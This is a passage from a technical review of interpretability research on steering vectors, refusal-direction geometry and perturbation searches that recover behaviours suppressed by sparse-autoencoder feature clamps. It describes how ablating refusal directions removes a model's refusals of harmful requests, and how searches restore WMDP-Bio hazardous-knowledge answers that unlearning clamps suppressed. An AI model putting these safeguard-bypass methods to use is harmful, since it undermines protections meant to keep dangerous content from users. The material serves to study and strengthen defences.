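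Vectors with the same effect can also have low similarity when no constraint makes them orthogonal. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained steering vectors for the same harmless function from several random seeds and found noticeably low cosine similarities between them. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a vector fitted on one dataset at layer 3 aligned with none of the vectors fitted on other datasets but still transferred to one of those datasets.

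*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a general reason why vectors pointing in different directions can have the same effect. Let $J$ be the Jacobian from a layer's state to the output scores. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, so to first order $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the output. If $v_0$ is large enough, $v + v_0$ can point in a very different direction from $v$.

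Venkatesh and Kurapath added random orthogonal unit vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two models. Across ten random seeds, the trait scores moved by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other. They also compared steering vectors from two extraction methods. The cosines between the two methods' vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case.

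The second comparison is weaker than it looks. One of the methods uses principal components, whose sign is arbitrary, so similar scores from two nearly opposed vectors could mean that neither had much effect. We would need to compare both with the unsteered model to tell.

### Cones of refusal directions

Some of the most detailed work on orthogonal directions concerns refusal, the trained tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. Earlier research found a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average state on harmless requests from its average state on harmful ones. Ablating this difference-in-means direction removes most refusals, which suggested that a single direction controls the behaviour.

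Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found whole regions of directions that do so. They trained sets of orthogonal unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every non-negative combination also controls refusal:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Bigl\{\, \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Bigr\} \setminus \{0\}$$

They call this region a concept cone. The coefficients can't be negative because a direction and its opposite would push the model in opposite ways. Wollschläger's team tested 256 random directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and markedly so at five dimensions in the smallest Gemma model. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, possibly because their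 residual streams are wider.

The directions in a cone may all act through one mechanism. Suppose a later component adds two coordinates of the state, and the model refuses when the sum exceeds 1.5. At the state $(1, 1)$ the sum is 2, so the model refuses. Ablating either coordinate lowers the sum to 1, and ablating any direction between them lowers it further, so the model stops refusing. Every direction in this two-dimensional cone therefore controls refusal through the same sum.

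### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether orthogonal refusal directions affect each other. They trained a direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, ablated one of the two, and measured the cosine between the model's state and the other direction at every layer, using 128 harmful instructions. Within a single layer, ablating a direction doesn't change the state's dot product with an orthogonal direction, but ablating the trained direction weakened the difference-in-means direction in later layers, and vice versa. They found similar interactions in two other models on a larger dataset.

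This led them to a stricter criterion. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent over a set of layers $L$ if, for every layer $l$ in $L$,

$$\cos\bigl(x^{(l)}, \lambda\bigr) = \cos\bigl(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\bigl(x^{(l)}, \mu\bigr) = \cos\bigl(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\bigr)$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the normal state at layer $l$, and $\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)}$ is the state after ablating $\mu$ at that layer and all earlier ones. Ablating one direction must leave the other as well represented as before throughout the network, even after any nonlinear effects accumulate.

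To find directions that meet this criterion, Wollschläger's team added a penalty to the training loss. For a new direction $r$ and an existing direction $v$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RepInd}} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L}\Bigl[\bigl(\cos(x^{(l)}, r) - \cos(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(v)}, r)\bigr)^2 + \bigl(\cos(x^{(l)}, v) - \cos(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(r)}, v)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The penalty had 200 times the weight of the main training term. It covered only the first 90 per cent of layers, because applying it closer to the output constrained the model's answers too much. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the team trained five candidates for each direction and kept the most effective. Each new direction had to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and of every direction already found.

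The search found several such directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the new direction and the difference-in-means direction barely affected each other's representation. Ablating any one of the new directions reduced refusal significantly more than ablating a random vector, though later ones had weaker effects. That decline may mean a model has only a few independent directions, or that each added constraint makes the training problem harder.

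In Gemma 2 2B, refusal fell further with each additional independent direction ablated, and ablating four or more together reduced refusal more than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

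### Independent directions with a shared effect

Representational independence improves on orthogonality because it accounts for an intervention's effects throughout the network. In a recovery test, the same kind of measurement could detect a perturbation that leaves the clamped feature at zero in one layer but restores its direction a few layers later.

This test would not expose every indirect reversal, as the two-coordinate sum shows. Ablating one coordinate does not affect the other, and this stays true throughout the network if no later layer mixes them. If the state had many other coordinates, the cosines would hardly change either, so the two directions would count as independent. Yet if an edit sets the first coordinate to zero, a search can restore the total to 2 by adding 1 to the second, much as in the earlier three-coordinate example.

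The gain from ablating several directions at once doesn't show that they act through separate mechanisms, because two inputs to one mechanism can produce the same additive pattern. For example, a model might refuse whenever the sum of two coordinates exceeds 0.5. If a prompt sets each coordinate above 0.5, ablating one won't stop the refusal, but ablating both will.

Cosine similarity is a sensible measure in that transformer layers normalise the stream before reading it, so a direction's share of the state matters more than its raw size. But the cosine can change for trivial reasons. If a state has a cosine of 0.2 with one direction, ablating that direction shortens the state and raises its cosine with every orthogonal direction by about 2 per cent. The definition also uses the same vector at every layer, so it can miss a concept that later layers represent along a different vector.

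The criterion covers only ablation, whereas a recovery search adds a vector, and the two operations can have different effects. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions for different kinds of refusal. Typical cosines between them were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. Adding any of them to Gemma 2 9B raised refusals in much the same way, as if all 11 acted on the same mechanism. Ablating any one of them removed at most 14.1 per cent of the model's refusals of harmful requests, while ablating a direction built from a mixture of all the categories removed 81.1 per cent.

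The addition result is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it seems, because at the reported strengths the model refused almost everything, including harmless requests. An SAE analysis gives better evidence. Joad and colleagues closely reconstructed each direction from a few refusal features, with average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97, and a small core of these features recurred across the categories.

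A further weakness is that Wollschläger's team trained all its directions towards the same target responses, some of which it produced by intervening on the difference-in-means direction. The team acknowledges that shared targets may keep the directions from capturing fully distinct mechanisms. Training towards one outcome favours directions that converge on whatever produces it. Recovery searches that train on a fixed answer have the same bias.

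Another approach is to compare behaviours instead of directions. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied two directions in Gemma 2 9B about 75 degrees apart, one for refusing harmful requests and one for refusing questions about the model itself. They tested independence by ablation rather than inferring it from the angle. Ablating 250 SAE features associated with the first direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 per cent and left refusals of questions about the model at 100 per cent. Ablating 250 features associated with the second cut refusals of questions about the model to 35 per cent and left refusals of harmful requests at 95 per cent.

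Such a double dissociation is hard to explain if both sets of features act only through one shared mechanism. However, the samples were small (10 to 20 prompts per category), and ablating the first set at a later layer also affected the other kind of refusal. The method also needs two behaviours that can change independently, whereas a recovery test usually has only one, the behaviour the edit suppressed.

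## Recovery experiments on single-layer feature clamps

With only one behaviour to test, researchers have to learn about its route by restricting how a search may bring it back. The main controlled experiment of this kind is the June 2026 study by Cui and colleagues. They clamped SAE features at a single layer in three settings: a linear classifier, a multiple-choice exam and a name-completion task. In each setting they compared a free search with one that had to stay orthogonal to the clamped features' encoder directions. (A fourth setting, refusal, involves several layers and needs a different projection.)

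### The search problem and its four constraints

The search starts from the clamped state $x_{\text{edited}}$. The optimiser can use all the model's weights, internal states and gradients, but it can't change the weights, remove the clamp or choose other features to clamp. It can only add a perturbation $\delta$. With $S$ for the set of clamped features, Cui's team states the ideal problem as

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x_{\text{edited}} + \delta)$$

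subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
A^\top \delta_\tau &= 0 \;\text{ at every optimised position } \tau && \text{(encoder orthogonality)}\\
\|f_S(x_{\text{edited}}+\delta) - c_S\| &\le \epsilon_{\text{act}} && \text{(activation stability)}\\
\|D_S\,(f_S(x_{\text{edited}}+\delta) - c_S)\| &\le \epsilon_{\text{dec}} && \text{(decode stability)}\\
\|\delta\|_F &\le \epsilon_\delta && \text{(perturbation budget)}
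\end{aligned}$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ falls as the behaviour returns. The vector $f_S$ holds the clamped features' readings, $c_S$ holds the clamp's target values, and the columns of $D_S$ are the features' decoder directions. The norm in the last line is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of $\delta$, so all token positions share a single budget.

The search enforces only encoder orthogonality (through the projection) and the budget (by shrinking $\delta$). Cui and colleagues check the two stability conditions afterwards, so a recovery can violate both and still count towards the recovery rate. In the unconstrained runs they drop the projection, so the search enforces only the budget.

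The clamp stays active throughout, but at a single layer this restricts the search less than one might expect. The formula adds $\delta$ to a state that the clamp has already changed, so the clamp doesn't remove what the search writes. An unconstrained search could choose

$$\delta = \sum_{i \in S} \bigl(f_i(x) - c_i\bigr)\, d_i$$

Adding the clamp's own shift with the sign reversed restores the original state exactly, so a solution exists whenever the budget is large enough for this vector. A high recovery rate in the unconstrained runs is therefore almost uninformative by itself, but it is useful as a baseline for the projected runs.

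### Recovering the verdict of a linear probe

The first setting comes from a test of SAE quality called Targeted Probe Perturbation, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, designed. They train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, for each of several related classes. The classes might be the professions of people in short biographies. They then zero the SAE features that contribute most to one probe and check whether that probe loses accuracy while the others keep theirs. A feature's contribution to a probe with weight vector $u$ is

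$$I_i = (d_i \cdot u)\,(\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{in}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{out}})$$

where the two averages are the feature's mean strength on texts inside and outside the class. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used suite of SAE evaluations, includes this test and adds the SAE remainder back after zeroing the features.

Cui and colleagues used the benchmark's own features at layer 5. They counted a text as a valid flip if the probe recognised it before the clamp and missed it afterwards. Averaged over the data sets, the unconstrained search recovered 0.819 of valid flips and the projected search 0.749. The projected search had lower mean reactivation of the clamped features (0.002, compared with 0.013 for the unconstrained search) and a higher rate of recovery with zero reactivation (0.680, compared with 0.103). Each cell in the table gives the unconstrained result first and the projected result second.

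| Data set | Recovery | Activation drift | Recovery with zero reactivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, set 1 | 0.831 / 0.754 | 0.248 / 0.059 | 0.128 / 0.715 |
| Biographies, set 2 | 0.803 / 0.745 | 0.041 / 0.034 | 0.140 / 0.703 |
| Biographies, set 3 | 0.720 / 0.629 | 0.050 / 0.040 | 0.107 / 0.710 |
| Product reviews | 0.924 / 0.869 | 0.039 / 0.022 | 0.035 / 0.594 |
| Average | 0.819 / 0.749 | 0.094 / 0.039 | 0.103 / 0.680 |

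The last column gives the rate of zero-reactivation recoveries, which Cui's team defines as cases where the behaviour returns and no clamped feature activates above a small threshold. If this were a share of valid flips, it couldn't exceed the recovery rate, but in the third set of biographies it is 0.710 and the recovery rate is 0.629, so the column probably uses a different denominator. If the figures are shares of successful recoveries, about 51 per cent of valid flips recovered without reactivation under the projection ($0.680 \times 0.749$), and about 8 per cent did so in the unconstrained runs.

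The fall in average drift also comes mostly from one data set, the first set of biographies. Without it, the average would fall from 0.043 to 0.032, rather than from 0.094 to 0.039.

The small reactivation that remains in the projected runs was probably there before the search began, since re-encoding can give a clamped feature a value different from the one it was set to.

The larger problem is that recovery is close to guaranteed in this setting. Karvonen's team applies the probe directly to the SAE's output at the same layer, so no further part of the language model runs between the clamp and the verdict. Suppose the clamp leaves the probe's score at $-m$, and the text counts as recognised once the score rises above zero. A perturbation changes the score by $u \cdot \delta$. If $\delta$ satisfies the orthogonality constraint, then $P\delta = \delta$, and because $P$ is symmetric,

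$$u \cdot \delta = u \cdot P\delta = (Pu) \cdot \delta \;\le\; \|Pu\|\,\|\delta\|$$

The two sides are equal when $\delta$ points along $Pu$. A projected search can therefore recover the verdict whenever $\epsilon_\delta \|Pu\| > m$. With a large enough budget, it succeeds unless the probe's weight vector lies in the span of the clamped encoder directions.

A long enough vector along $Pu$ would also make the probe assign any other text to the class, including a biography of someone in a different profession. Injection is therefore always possible here, and the recovery rate mainly reflects how far the budget and the optimiser could move a linear score. The unconstrained runs support this reading, because they failed on 18 per cent of valid flips even though a free search can always raise a linear score if it can move far enough. Those failures therefore can't be evidence that the model lacked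 a route.

The clamped features are not a complete bottleneck for the probe by the definition Cui's team uses. But almost no set of features could meet this definition, because the encoder directions would have to account for everything the probe reads.

The benchmark itself may also be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the probe metric on synthetic data with known true features. When the top ten features were removed, the metric's scores had a correlation of −0.03 with how well each SAE had found the true features. On a real model, scores for larger feature sets fell as the SAEs received more training. Cui and colleagues use the benchmark's method for choosing features, not its scores, so this criticism applies only indirectly. Still, if that method often picks poor features, a recovery after clamping them is weak evidence about what would happen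 with better-chosen ones.

### Recovering answers to multiple-choice questions

The second setting measures the model's answers to WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that researchers use as a stand-in for hazardous biology knowledge. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) developed the clamp for this task in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They choose features that are often active on biology text and rarely active on ordinary encyclopedia text, then hold each one at a negative value whenever it becomes active.

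The negative value matters because when Farrell's team set one such feature to zero on an example question, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. The answer changed fully only when the value reached about −18 to −20. The unlearning test in *SAEBench* uses more negative values, from −25 to −200, on 10 or 20 features at once.

To exclude lucky guesses, Cui and colleagues kept only questions that the unedited model answered correctly under all 24 orders of the four options. In Farrell's work, one of the two models passed this strict filter on only 172 questions. A valid flip is one order of one question in which the clamp makes the model choose wrongly, and a recovery counts only if the correct choice returns in the same order. The unconstrained search recovered all 91 valid flips, and the projected search recovered 90 with zero measured drift.

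The 91 flips are a smaller sample than they appear, because one question can supply up to 24 of them and all 91 could come from as few as four questions. Cui's team gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 94.0 to 99.8 per cent for the projected rate, but the formula assumes that every flip is independent, which is unlikely for flips from different orders of the same question.

A negative clamp also makes drift harder to interpret. An SAE feature can't have a negative reading, so its reading is zero once the clamp has pushed its pre-activation well below zero. If the clamp lowers the pre-activation to −25 and an unconstrained search raises it to −1, the search has undone most of the edit, but the reading is still zero. Drift can therefore understate reversal in the unconstrained runs. The projected runs don't have this problem, because the projection holds the pre-activation itself constant.

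We can thus rule out direct reversal at the clamped layer for the 90 projected recoveries. Indirect reversal remains a serious possibility because a negative clamp adds a large vector to the state whenever it detects the topic, and this vector may suppress answers merely by pushing the state outside its normal range. Farrell and colleagues tested this by keeping the original features as detectors but replacing their decoder directions with those of random features. The random directions were much less effective than the real ones at suppressing answers in Gemma 2 2B, but about as effective in the older Gemma 2B.

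If a clamp works mainly by disruption, a search can succeed by cancelling enough of that disruption for the later layers to function normally again. The orthogonality constraint allows this, as the earlier two-coordinate example showed. The model would then answer through its usual route, and the recovery would not be a bypass.

Whichever explanation is correct, it is unsurprising that the knowledge survives somewhere in the model because, as Farrell's team points out, a clamp doesn't change the weights. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports a clear example that needs no search, in which ablating a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but not from understanding it. The recovery experiment would add most if it showed how the model reaches the knowledge while the clamp is active.

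The vector may also inject the answer, since the loss in the search directly rewards the correct letter. Cui and colleagues report no matching search for a wrong letter. A researcher could also take the vector found for one of the 24 answer orders and apply it to another order of the same question, where the correct answer has a different letter. The model should choose the correct answer under its new letter if the vector restores access to the knowledge, but choose the original letter again if the vector only raises that letter's score.

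### How large a perturbation the search needs

Cui and colleagues also varied the budget on six valid flips from the same exam. The projected search recovered none at budgets of 0 and 2, four at 5, and all six at 10, so a budget of 20 could not recover more. The unconstrained search also recovered all six at the larger budgets.

The budget 0 control reruns the clamped model with no perturbation. None of the answers came back, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the later recoveries. The result at budget 2 shows that a very small perturbation isn't enough.

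Cui's team concludes that recovery does not merely result from a large perturbation. The evidence partly supports this, since recovery did not require doubling the budget from 10 to 20. Whether 10 counts as small depends on the length of the state. In one of the refusal runs, perturbations of length 40 were about 5 per cent as long as the state, which suggests that 10 is small, though the experiments may differ in the layer and the number of token positions. It would be better to compare the perturbation with the shift produced by the clamp itself. A perturbation much shorter than that shift can't undo the whole edit, although it could still cancel the part that matters to later layers.

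Either explanation would also account for failure at low budgets and success at higher ones, because a vector has to be long enough to take effect whether it opens another route or writes in the answer. The linear probe is the simplest example of this threshold, since a projected search fails below a budget of $m/\|Pu\|$ and can succeed above it. The position of the threshold is also uncertain with only six flips. Even if the flips are independent, four successes out of six are compatible with a true recovery rate from about 30 to 90 per cent.

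### Recovering the right name in GPT-2 Small

The third setting is indirect-object identification, a standard task in circuit research. For example, the model should complete "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". Researchers subtract the score for the subject, "Tom", from the score for the indirect object, "Anna", so a positive difference means the model is more likely to produce "Anna".

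Cui and colleagues chose SAE features in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, that contributed positively to this difference. Clamping them turned the difference from positive to negative on 37 prompts. The search then acted at the position where the model predicts the name, and both versions of the search recovered all 37 cases. The projected search left less drift than the other version. On average, only 0.016 of the clamped features became active again under the projected search, and most of its recoveries showed no reactivation.

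The language model continues to run after the clamp here, so this setting is more informative than the probe. But there is a short path from the perturbation to the score. With $\gamma$ for a name's word vector and $\lambda$ for the model's final state, as before, the score difference is

$$(\gamma_{\text{Anna}} - \gamma_{\text{Tom}}) \cdot \lambda$$

Since the residual stream carries additions forward, a perturbation along $P(\gamma_{\text{Anna}} - \gamma_{\text{Tom}})$ could reach the output directly, changed only by the model's final rescaling, and raise the difference. Later layers might weaken it, so success isn't guaranteed, whereas it is with the probe. Still, we would expect 37 recoveries out of 37 if the search could just write the name into the stream.

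A genuine bypass is more plausible here than in the other settings, because *Conditional Co-Ablation* showed that models can have backup attention heads for name completion. Later layers can also copy the right name from earlier positions, since the sentence still contains both names. One could test whether the backup heads are responsible by disabling them and applying the recovered perturbation again. If the right name still returned, the recovery would not depend on those heads.

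### What the projected runs add

In the projected runs, the recovery rate fell by 7 percentage points with the probe, by one case out of 91 on the exam, and not at all on the name task. If a search could bring back the behaviour only by reactivating the clamped features, these runs would have failed completely. The study's most secure result is therefore that recovery does not require direct reversal in these settings.

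The unconstrained searches nevertheless reactivated the clamped features often. If the zero-reactivation figures are shares of successful recoveries, about 90 per cent of the unconstrained recoveries on the probe involved some reactivation. But the projected search recovered 91 per cent as many cases as the unconstrained one, so the search usually reactivated the features when it could, even where another solution was available. Someone who ran only the unconstrained search would see many reversals and might wrongly conclude that the behaviour depended on reactivation.

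The gap in recovery rates is only a rough measure of dependence on direct reversal. The projection removes part of the useful gradient, so a projected search can fail because it needs a slightly longer vector than the budget allows. This probably explains some of the 7-point gap on the probe, since both versions would succeed on every text with a large enough budget. The gap also excludes indirect reversals, because they satisfy the projection. Even where the gap is zero, as on the name task, the search could have restored the old inputs to later layers in every case.

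### Limits of the experiments

Cui and colleagues present the search as a white-box diagnostic, which needs access to the model's internal states and gradients. They caution against reading it as an attack usable directly on a deployed model. This limit matters little for the bottleneck question, which is about what the model can do under the clamp rather than what an outsider could achieve.

A more serious limit is that the search runs separately for each input and fits each vector to the answer it should produce. A single perturbation shared across many questions would be much harder to explain as injection, because one fixed vector can't contain a different answer for every question.

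Farrell and colleagues describe a result of this kind by Arditi and Chughtai, who studied a method that unlearns by fine-tuning the weights. Removing one direction from all the model's intermediate states brought back a significant fraction of the lost knowledge. A single direction could hardly have supplied all those answers, so injection is unlikely and the model must have retained much of the knowledge. But Arditi and Chughtai suggest that the method works partly by adding a large vector to the state, so removing the direction may simply have reversed the edit. Unlike their test, the projected search excludes direct reversal, but it leaves injection open.

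Cui's team also limits its claim to the features, dictionaries and models it tested, and notes that denser dictionaries, broader clamps or edits trained to resist recovery might behave differently. Other evidence suggests that the choice of dictionary matters. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) suppressed features tied to fictional authors in four models. They measured selectivity, the increase in the model's loss on text it should forget divided by the increase on text it should keep. When they enlarged the dictionary from about 4,000 to 64,000 features, selectivity rose from 1.08 to 5.52 in GPT-2 Large but fell from 2.34 to 2.03 in GPT-2 Small. The best layer also varied between models without a clear pattern.

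Hatua and colleagues found that clamps built by the same method can differ greatly in what they suppress, even within one family of models. A recovery rate for one dictionary at one layer is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for another. They did not run recovery searches, so their results don't show whether a more selective clamp is harder to get around.

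## Edits across several layers and the feature-map Jacobian

An encoder projection protects clamped features at a single layer. When an edit clamps features at several layers, a perturbation can pass the check at the layer where it enters the network and still change a clamped feature at a later layer. Cui and colleagues faced this problem in their fourth setting, refusal, and replaced the fixed encoder directions with a single Jacobian that covers all the clamped features.

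### How a perturbation reaches a later clamp

Suppose an edit clamps one feature at layer 8 and another at layer 12, and a search adds $\delta$ at layer 8. The encoder projection keeps the layer-8 feature where it is. By layer 12, however, the residual stream contains $\delta$ plus everything the layers in between wrote in response to it. For a small perturbation the total change is $M\delta$, where $M$ is the Jacobian from the layer-8 state to the layer-12 state. If $w$ is the later feature's encoder direction, its pre-activation changes by

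$$w \cdot M\delta = (M^\top w)\cdot\delta$$

The search therefore has to avoid the direction $M^\top w$, which need not lie in the span of the layer-8 encoder directions. Avoiding $w$ itself would be enough only if the layers in between changed nothing.

The clamp at layer 12 stays active and cancels part of the change. If the feature's reading rises by $\varepsilon$ before the clamp, the clamp subtracts an extra $\varepsilon d$, and the re-encoded reading rises by $\varepsilon(1 - w \cdot d)$. With $w \cdot d = 0.9$, a tenth of the change remains. Low drift measured after a later clamp is therefore partly due to that clamp, whether or not the search satisfies any constraint.

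### The feature map and its projection

Let $S$ be the set of clamped features, each labelled by its layer $m$ and its index $i$. When the clamped model runs with $\delta$ added, feature $(m, i)$ has the reading $z_{m,i}(\delta)$, and the clamp's set value is $c_{m,i}$. Cui's team collects all the deviations in one vector, the feature map:

$$\Phi(\delta) = \bigl(z_{m,i}(\delta) - c_{m,i}\bigr)_{(m,i)\in S}$$

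At step $t$ of the search, the Jacobian of this map is

$$J_t = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \delta}\bigg|_{\delta = \delta_t}$$

Each row of $J_t$ belongs to one clamped feature and points in the direction that changes it fastest. The search multiplies its gradient $g$ by

$$P_t = I - J_t^\top (J_t J_t^\top)^{+} J_t$$

and takes a step. It then recomputes $J_t$, because the network may respond differently at the new point. The proof for the encoder projection carries over: $J_t P_t = 0$, so a step along $P_t g$ changes none of the clamped features to first order.

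The encoder projection is the special case with one layer and active features, where the Jacobian is $A^\top$ at every step and the guarantee is exact at any step size. With several layers, the guarantee is only approximate. The set values $c_{m,i}$ drop out when we differentiate, so the projection keeps each feature near its current reading, even if that reading is already wrong.

### A worked example

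In an example with a three-coordinate state, a clamped feature at the first layer reads along $a = (1, 0, 0)$. An edit $\delta$ to that state changes the reading of a clamped feature at a later layer by $\delta_2 + \delta_3$, so that feature's row of the Jacobian is $(0, 1, 1)$.

| Step | Change in the first feature | Change in the later feature |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

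Both steps pass the single-layer check, but only $(0, 1, -1)$ passes the check on both features. The Jacobian and its projection are

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the behaviour returns as the second coordinate rises, so the most helpful direction is $(0, 1, 0)$. The encoder projection leaves this direction unchanged, so the search moves the later feature. The Jacobian projection turns it into $(0, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, which still raises the second coordinate but moves neither feature.

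If we add a quadratic term, the later feature's reading changes by $\delta_2 + \delta_3 + \delta_2^2$. The Jacobian at the starting point stays the same, but a step of $s\,(0, 1, -1)$ now changes the reading by $s^2$, which is only 0.01 for $s = 0.1$, 1 for $s = 1$ and 4 for $s = 2$.

Recomputing the Jacobian at each step reduces the error. At a later point, the feature's row is $(0,\, 1 + 2\delta_2,\, 1)$. If the search raises the second coordinate from 0 to 1 in $N$ equal steps, each along a direction that the current Jacobian allows, each step adds an error of $1/N^2$, for a total of $1/N$. Ten steps leave the reading off by 0.1, compared with 1 for a single step.

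The errors accumulate because nothing pulls the feature back. A researcher could fix this by adding a correction after each step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - J^\top (J J^\top)^{+}\bigl(\Phi(\delta) - \Phi(0)\bigr)$$

In the example, one such correction after the tenth step reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.0009. The update that Cui and colleagues describe only projects the gradient.

The size limit on $\delta$ causes further drift. At a single layer, shrinking a perturbation keeps it orthogonal to the encoder directions. Here, $(0, 1, -2)$ leaves the later feature's reading unchanged, but halving it to $(0, 0.5, -1)$ lowers the reading by 0.25. This drift probably affected the refusal experiments, where the perturbations' mean and median lengths were both 40.000, which suggests that nearly every search ended at its size limit.

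### How far the guarantee reaches

A Jacobian is a linear approximation, and research on attribution patching suggests that such approximations can be poor in language models. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effects of activation patching without rerunning the model for every component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared these estimates with the true effects on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most influential components, the average error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the spread of true effects. Most of this error came from a quadratic term that depends on the rest of the network. This network-wide curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's own and almost uncorrelated with it, so inspecting the edited layer alone would not reveal the problem. *AtP* (2024) had already identified near-saturated attention as one cause.

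These experiments replaced whole activations, a larger change than one step of a recovery search, so they probably overstate the error per step. But they do show that a Jacobian computed once, at the start, isn't reliable for the whole perturbation. Zhang and Wang also found that splitting the change into smaller steps helps. In one case, their second-order correction raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent, but applying the same correction in five steps brought it down to 18 per cent.

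Ideally, a researcher could calculate how small a step must be to keep drift within a given maximum. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) provides part of that calculation, a bound on how strongly an attention head responds to a change in one token's key or value. The bound held at all 12 sites tested in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Khemais did not chain it across layers and expects a chained bound to be loose.

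**Inactive features.** A feature that reads zero usually has zero gradient, so its row of the Jacobian vanishes and the projection does not constrain it. The problem is worse in SAEs such as those in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. In these SAEs, a feature reads zero until its pre-activation passes a learned threshold, then jumps to its full value. With a threshold of 2 and a pre-activation of 1.9, a step that adds 0.2 takes the reading from 0 to 2.1. The next Jacobian includes the feature, but the projection then holds it near 2.1 instead of returning it to zero. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that the thresholds for Gemma 2 2B seem to rise with depth, so these jumps may be larger in later layers.

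This weakness matters most when a clamp sets features to zero. One remedy is to define $\Phi$ with pre-activations, whose gradients don't vanish below the threshold. The constraint would then be too strict, because it would also forbid pushing an inactive feature further below its threshold. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) discusses another remedy for vanishing gradients, which is to average the gradient along a path. The average would pick up features that switch on along the way.

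The Jacobian projection rules out some indirect reversals, but not all of them. It protects only the features in $S$, so if the edit missed a second feature with a similar role, the search can use that feature freely. The search can also re-create the edited features' effect after the last clamped layer, where $\Phi$ does not measure any features.

Researchers could extend $\Phi$ to features that the edit never clamped. In the capital-city example, they could clamp the California feature at one layer and add rows for California features at later layers. These features would probably be inactive while the clamp is on, so the rows would have to use pre-activations. A search that still restored "Sacramento" would be better evidence of a bypass, if the list of later California features was reasonably complete.

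Computing the gradient of the loss takes one backward pass through the network, while computing the Jacobian ordinarily takes one per row. Monitoring 20 features at 10 token positions would add 200 backward passes per step. This is feasible for small tests. The main refusal comparison by Cui's team, on 24 prompts, took about four GPU-hours.

### Null-space constraints in editing and steering

The Jacobian projection confines each step to the null space of $J_t$, the set of vectors that $J_t$ sends to zero. Other researchers use the same algebra to limit the side effects of an edit.

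Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, change facts stored in a model's weights. They treat a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key, such as a representation of "the Eiffel Tower is located in", into a value that represents "Paris". If the columns of $K_0$ are the keys of facts to preserve, a weight change $D$ leaves those facts alone whenever $DK_0 = 0$, because then

$$(W + D)K_0 = WK_0$$

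Fang's team estimates $K_0$ from 100,000 facts and projects $D$ onto the span of the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ whose eigenvalues are at most 0.01. The team computes the projection matrix once and reuses it for every edit.

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which inspired the projections in the recovery experiments, applies the idea to internal states. It adds a correction $\lambda\Delta h$ to a state $h$. A projection makes $\Delta h$ nearly zero on a sample of harmless prompts, and a regression then fits $\Delta h$ to a refusal direction on harmful ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the average rate of successful defence against seven kinds of attack from 48 to 92 per cent, while the average score on four tests of ordinary ability stayed at 67. Adding the refusal direction to every prompt stopped all the attacks but cut the ability score to 29. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment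 Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) later extended the approach to safety training, and *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended it to models that also process images.

AlphaEdit and AlphaSteer use the null space of sampled data to keep an edit from disturbing other inputs. A recovery test instead uses the null space of feature gradients on a single input, to keep a search from undoing the edit. If the constraint fails, the model refuses harmless requests in AlphaSteer, while in a recovery test a researcher may mistake a reversal for a bypass.

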